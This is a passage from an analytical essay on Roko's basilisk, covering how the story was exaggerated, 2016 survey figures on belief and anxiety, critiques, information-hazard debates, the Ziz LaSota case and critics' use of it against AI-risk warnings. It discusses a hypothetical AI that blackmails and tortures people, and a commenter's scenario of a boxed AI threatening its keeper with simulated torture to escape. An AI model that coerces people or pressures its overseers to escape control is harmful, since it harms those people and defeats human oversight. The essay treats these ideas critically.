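Smaller details changed too. Yudkowsky had pasted Roko's sentence about nightmares at SIAI above his reply, and IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk* ran the two together as a single quotation, so Yudkowsky appears to be the one reporting the nightmares. Accounts of the harm also became more severe. Roko had mentioned one person with terrible nightmares, and the New York Observer later reported a rumour that a reader had had a nervous breakdown. Wikipedia then said Yudkowsky had stated that the post caused "some readers to have nervous breakdowns", which none of its three sources supported. Yudkowsky's own phrase about "actual psychological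 damage" probably contributed to the exaggeration.

### How many people believed it?

There is good evidence that the idea distressed some people, including Roko himself and the person at SIAI. Worried LessWrong readers also emailed RationalWiki's editors for help coping with it, and the editors added a section of advice to their article. They don't say how many people wrote. Some of these readers were frightened even though they were fairly sure the argument was silly.

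There is less evidence that people believed in the basilisk. Michael Anissimov, SIAI's former advocacy director, belonged to the neoreactionary movement, which opposes democracy. In 2013 he told fellow members that people were foolish not to take the basilisk seriously. Gwern, a prolific LessWrong contributor, reported that "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously". He found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people were so confident about who was affected.

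The best numbers come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which had 3,083 responses. About half of the respondents answered these questions:

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about the basilisk? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%): only because they worry about everything | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you currently worrying about it? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%): only because they worry about everything | 1,522 (94.5%) |
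| Is Roko's argument for the basilisk correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%): but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 1,055 (71.8%) |

The respondents chose to take part, so these percentages may not hold for LessWrong users in general. People fascinated by the subject may have been more likely to answer than people embarrassed by it.

People can also feel anxious about an argument they think is false, and the first question counts even a second of unease. On another question, 93 people said they had once worried about the basilisk for more than an hour, including 13 who had worried for a month or more. But the answers aren't very consistent, because more than 800 people gave a length of time they had spent worrying, while only 331 reported any anxiety. Many of the 800 may have counted time they spent just thinking about the argument.

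The 5.1% who called the argument correct may also overstate how many people believed it. Eight of the 75 said elsewhere that they didn't know what the basilisk was, and a few people in any survey will agree with almost anything. Only about half of the 75 thought that such thought experiments were dangerous for reasons of decision theory, which is odd if they expected a future AI to punish them. Some may have been agreeing with Roko's actual conclusion, that nobody should build such an AI.

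The survey can also be used to check two claims by outsiders. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely to report anxiety about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger for people with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder, so Auerbach's friend seems to have been wrong to single out autism. Even within the community, most people had learned of the argument secondhand. Only 323 said they had read it in Roko's post, almost the same as the 314 who had read it on RationalWiki.

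The published results of the 2023 survey, which had 558 responses, include no question about the basilisk, so they can't show whether the worry has faded.

In the 2016 survey, people who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI. This may be because people who worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, which is a more ordinary reason to donate than the basilisk's threat. Those who called the argument correct made up about 5% of the people who answered the question, and they reported giving $6,601 in total, about 5% of all the donations in the survey.

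## What lessons have been drawn from it?

Outsiders have mostly treated the basilisk as evidence that something is wrong with LessWrong, while the site's users have mostly treated it as an example of how not to handle a frightening idea. Both views have some merit, though some of the criticism assumes that many people believed the argument, and probably very few did.

### Blaming the premises

David Auerbach ended his Slate article by saying that the basilisk worried him less than people who believe they have "transcended conventional morality". He meant Yudkowsky and his associates. People who trust a calculation over ordinary moral feeling can end up defending almost anything. Yudkowsky's argument about torture and dust specks is one example, and Roko used the same kind of calculation to explain why a benevolent AI might torture donors.

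In this case, though, both Roko and Yudkowsky sided with ordinary morality. Roko thought the punishment was so terrible that nobody should build an AI that might inflict it. According to the Alignment Forum page on the affair, Yudkowsky denied that such an AI would count as friendly or even utilitarian, since torture and blackmail go against common human values. Auerbach could still be right about what such people might do in other situations, but one forum post that nearly everyone rejected is weak evidence for that.

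RationalWiki's criticism is harder to answer. Its editors point out that LessWrong endorsed most of the argument's premises. Yudkowsky had already supplied the decision theory, the plan for a good AI and the view about simulated copies that Roko used. Rob Bensinger replies that Roko was only one user, and that the others promptly rejected what he wrote. That is a good answer to people who say LessWrong believed in the basilisk, but it doesn't address RationalWiki's point about the premises. A better answer is that the argument needs all its premises, so you can consistently accept most of them and reject the conclusion. Still, LessWrong's support for most of the premises helps explain why the argument came from there.

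LessWrong users also argued about what lesson to draw. One wrote that any "rationality" that leads people to such absurd ideas must be faulty. Another replied that it is better to be able to think of absurd ideas and then find their flaws than to be unable to think of them at all. This user compared a new idea to a species that reaches an island where it has no predators, because the counterarguments take time to arrive. A third user objected that plenty of other groups come up with interesting ideas without frightening themselves, and that most atheists just laugh at the basilisk.

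The island comparison is a fair defence of the commenters, who found serious flaws in the idea within hours, but a poor defence of the ban, which blocked further criticism on the forum. It is reasonable to judge a forum by its rules, and for five years LessWrong banned discussion of the idea as dangerous, although many users objected.

### The comparison with religion

The anthropologist Beth Singler treats the affair as an example of implicit religion, meaning secular commitments that work in people's lives much as religious ones do. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, she considers what the argument owes to older religious arguments and how the community reacted to it. She also looks at how people imagine the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligent AI, as a being that can act on its own wishes. Her sources include Roko's deleted post, Yudkowsky's comments and Reddit threads in which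 people try to defeat the basilisk.

Singler finds a tension in these communities between their members' desire to perfect human rationality, which they contrast with the religion they look down on, and their return to religious themes and stories. Auerbach had made the same point more crudely, comparing the singularity, as Yudkowsky and much of LessWrong imagined it, to the arrival of a machine God. Forum posts are good evidence of how some people talked about the basilisk, but they can't show how many thought of it this way.

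Roko's basilisk resembles a religious story of judgment, in which an all-powerful being brings the dead back and judges them partly by how much money they gave. But an argument can resemble a religious one and still be sound. Someone who warns that an asteroid will hit the Earth sounds like a prophet of the apocalypse, but we decide whether to believe the warning by checking the asteroid's orbit.

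The comparison is more useful for finding flaws. Philosophers have been criticising Pascal's wager for centuries, and some of their objections also apply to the basilisk, including the many-gods objection that eventually persuaded Roko. Singler cites a response by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge to a paper called "Belief in the Singularity Is Fideistic", meaning that the belief relies on faith instead of reason. That charge is more serious than pointing out a resemblance, but to support it, a critic has to show that the reasons people give for expecting superintelligence are bad.

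### What to do with a frightening idea

LessWrong users have mostly criticised the ban. Bensinger argued that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair Roko's argument, he shouldn't have drawn attention to it by scolding Roko in public. If Yudkowsky didn't think so, or stopped thinking so, Bensinger considered a long ban a bad way to teach people to be careful with real hazards.

Yudkowsky defended the deletion by comparing it to "BLIT", the story behind the basilisk's name, in which villains spray a deadly image on walls and the good characters try to erase it. But a clean wall doesn't show that an image was ever there, whereas people who have already read a discussion notice when a moderator deletes it and ask what happened.

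The Alignment Forum page advises anyone who comes across a serious information hazard to be careful about censoring it visibly, because forbidden ideas make people curious and some enjoy passing them on as a prank. The page quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper "Information Hazards", which says that in many cases "the best response is no response", meaning to carry on as though the hazard didn't exist.

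Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading *true* information. Instructions for making nerve gas are a clear case, because they are dangerous whether or not anyone draws attention to them, and ignoring them may not prevent harm. The basilisk doesn't fit the definition well, because it frightened people who believed a bad argument or couldn't rule it out. They needed a good rebuttal, but the ban removed the rebuttals along with the argument.

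One LessWrong user doubted that censorship usually backfires, since people notice it only when it fails. On a Reddit forum about technology, for example, a program removed every post about Tesla for more than a year before anyone realised. So the basilisk could be a rare failure of a method that normally works. This is a good objection to the general claim that censorship spreads ideas, but Yudkowsky's censorship was unusually conspicuous because he wrote an angry comment in capital letters before deleting anything. The Alignment Forum page warns against drawing strong conclusions from one odd incident.

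Yudkowsky also thought that nobody could benefit from reading about the basilisk. A commenter on Bensinger's announcement disagreed, arguing that an AI trying to escape from a box might threaten its keeper with simulated torture, as in Armstrong's story about Dave, and that a keeper who had heard such threats before would be less likely to panic.

Another lesson is about reputation. In an essay discussed on the Alignment Forum page, Peter Hurford argues that people have a limited supply of "weirdness points". Persuading anyone of veganism, anarchism or mind-body dualism is hard, and if you argue for all three at once, people will decide you have strange beliefs and stop listening. Roko combined acausal trade, an all-powerful AI and quantum lottery tickets, each of which was strange on its own.

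Ozy Frantz replied that holding back your weird opinions for later can also backfire. If your audience is used to hearing conventional opinions from you, a sudden passionate case for caring about insect suffering may make them think you have gone crazy. The best policy probably depends on whom you want to reach. The basilisk may put off conventional computer scientists but attract people who like unorthodox ideas. One user posted it without LessWrong ever deciding to risk its reputation on the idea, and the ban then made it the best-known thing about the forum.

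### Errors the argument illustrates

The basilisk is a good example of a mistake that Yudkowsky had written about in 2007, which is to judge a story more probable because it has more detail. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* US-Soviet relations would be suspended. The second can't be more likely than the first, since it is one of the ways the first could happen. But the second group gave it about three times the probability, presumably because the invasion explained why relations would break down.

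Roko's story gains plausibility in the same way. If someone tells you that a future AI will torture people, you will probably wonder why it would bother. Roko's answers involved donations and precommitment. Each answer makes the story easier to believe, but it also adds something that has to be true. A detail can still be informative. If you thought an AI could have no motive for torture, learning of a possible motive should make you somewhat less confident that it wouldn't torture anyone. But the detailed story can't be more likely than the bare claim that an AI will torture people for some reason.

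An absurd conclusion is also a reason to recheck the premises. If some premises together entail a conclusion, the probability that they are all true can't be higher than the probability of the conclusion. So if you give the punishment one chance in a million, you can't consistently give Roko's premises, taken together, one chance in ten. You have to change one of these numbers, and logic alone doesn't determine which. Sometimes a conclusion that seems absurd is right, as when astronomers had good evidence that the Earth moves, an idea that once seemed ridiculous. Roko had an unfinished decision theory and some guesses about a machine that nobody knew how to build, so it made more sense to doubt his premises.

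Some readers may have felt that they couldn't do this because they had already accepted timeless decision theory. Auerbach wrote that the danger arises "if you've committed yourself to timeless decision theory", as though accepting the theory would leave you at the mercy of any blackmailer. But a decision theory is a proposal about which choices are rational, so if it recommends something disastrous, you can conclude that it's wrong. You can't reject a theory every time you dislike what it recommends, or it would be useless, but giving in to every threat would be a serious defect. According to the Alignment Forum page, if timeless decision theory turned out to be open to blackmail, that would suggest it isn't the best theory.

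Yudkowsky's own approach is to make threats unprofitable. Suppose you and another person can split $10 if you agree on how to divide it, and get nothing if you don't. You think $5 each is fair, but the other person demands $6. Yudkowsky would have you accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding $6 earns the other person slightly less on average than the $5 they would get from an even split. He was writing about agents who race to commit themselves first, not about Roko's post, but the idea also applies to blackmail.

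Another lesson is that a group can lose touch with ordinary opinion. People who have discussed simulated copies and acausal trade for years may forget how strange these ideas are, and outsiders who laugh at them can remind them. Ridicule isn't a very reliable check, though, because people can make almost any idea sound ridiculous. LessWrong also had its own critics, who objected to Roko's argument the day he posted it.

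### Ziz LaSota

In 2025 the New York Times reported that the blogger Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with the basilisk. LaSota was once involved in the rationalist community, the social movement that grew up around LessWrong. Journalists describe her as the leader of the "Zizians", a small group that the authorities have linked to six deaths. According to Newsday, her lawyers say she rejects the term.

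According to a passage from her blog quoted in the Times, she had come to believe that if she persisted in trying to save the world, all the unfriendly AIs would join forces and torture her "until the end of the universe". This reverses Roko's threat, in which the AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. The many-gods objection relies on rival threats of this kind. But someone who is already frightened may think only about the threat that seems aimed at them, without comparing it with the opposite one.

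Police in Maryland arrested LaSota and two other people, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, in February 2025. In March 2026, Courthouse News reported that all three faced state charges of trespassing and illegal possession of guns and drugs. LaSota also faced a charge of obstructing the investigation into the deaths of Zajko's parents and a federal charge of possessing guns as a fugitive, to which she had pleaded not guilty. The Banner reported at the time that her exact role was unclear, and prosecutors hadn't charged her in any of the deaths.

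That month a federal judge ordered an evaluation of whether she was mentally competent to stand trial. He also doubted that her state trial would begin in June as planned, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal. In June prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents. In November, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026) reported that LaSota would represent herself in the federal gun case.

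None of this is evidence that the basilisk led anyone to violence. The passage from LaSota's blog shows only that she was afraid of the idea.

Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation in the same community, gave the Times a broader explanation of the group's beliefs. She said that people who expect AI either to bring utopia or to kill everybody are already part of the way towards a doomsday cult. That may well be true, but a forecast can be unhealthy to dwell on and still be correct.

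### The basilisk and other warnings about AI

In 2025 and 2026, critics also brought up the basilisk to dismiss warnings about superintelligence in general. One target was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. The critics argue, roughly, that people who took the basilisk seriously aren't worth listening to about AI. This sounds stronger if Yudkowsky's followers believe in the basilisk, as West Coast Stat Views claimed in 2026.

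A failed argument casts doubt on another if both rely on the same faulty premise. The book doesn't rely on acausal blackmail or simulated copies. In its scenario, the AI has goals that nobody intended and kills people in the course of pursuing them, whether or not they ever thought about the AI. Roko's AI was almost the opposite, because humanity had successfully built it to act on humanity's considered wishes. Both arguments assume that people can build a superintelligent AI and that it would be extremely powerful. But the basilisk fails even if this is true, because donors know far too little about the AI for it to blackmail them.

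Some warnings about AI share a weakness with the basilisk. Someone who says we should put everything else aside because of a tiny chance of extinction is multiplying a small probability by enormous stakes, and the same reasoning would justify obeying the punishing AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is the likely outcome, so their argument doesn't rely on a tiny probability. A critic has to show that they are wrong about the odds, and comparing their argument to the basilisk doesn't show that.

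A bad argument can also be a reason to trust someone's judgment less, which matters to readers who can't assess the technical arguments themselves and have to decide whom to believe. But the basilisk was Roko's argument, not Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's mistakes were to treat a very remote danger as urgent and to misjudge how people would react when he shouted about it. The first mistake is a fair reason to trust him slightly less about AI risk.

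The basilisk shouldn't count for much against Yudkowsky's warnings about AI, because critics chose it for being embarrassing, and any forum where almost anyone can post will eventually produce something embarrassing. His record of predictions about AI would be a much better guide to his judgment. He also isn't the only one giving these warnings. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in the field, signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and neither of them had anything to do with Roko's post.
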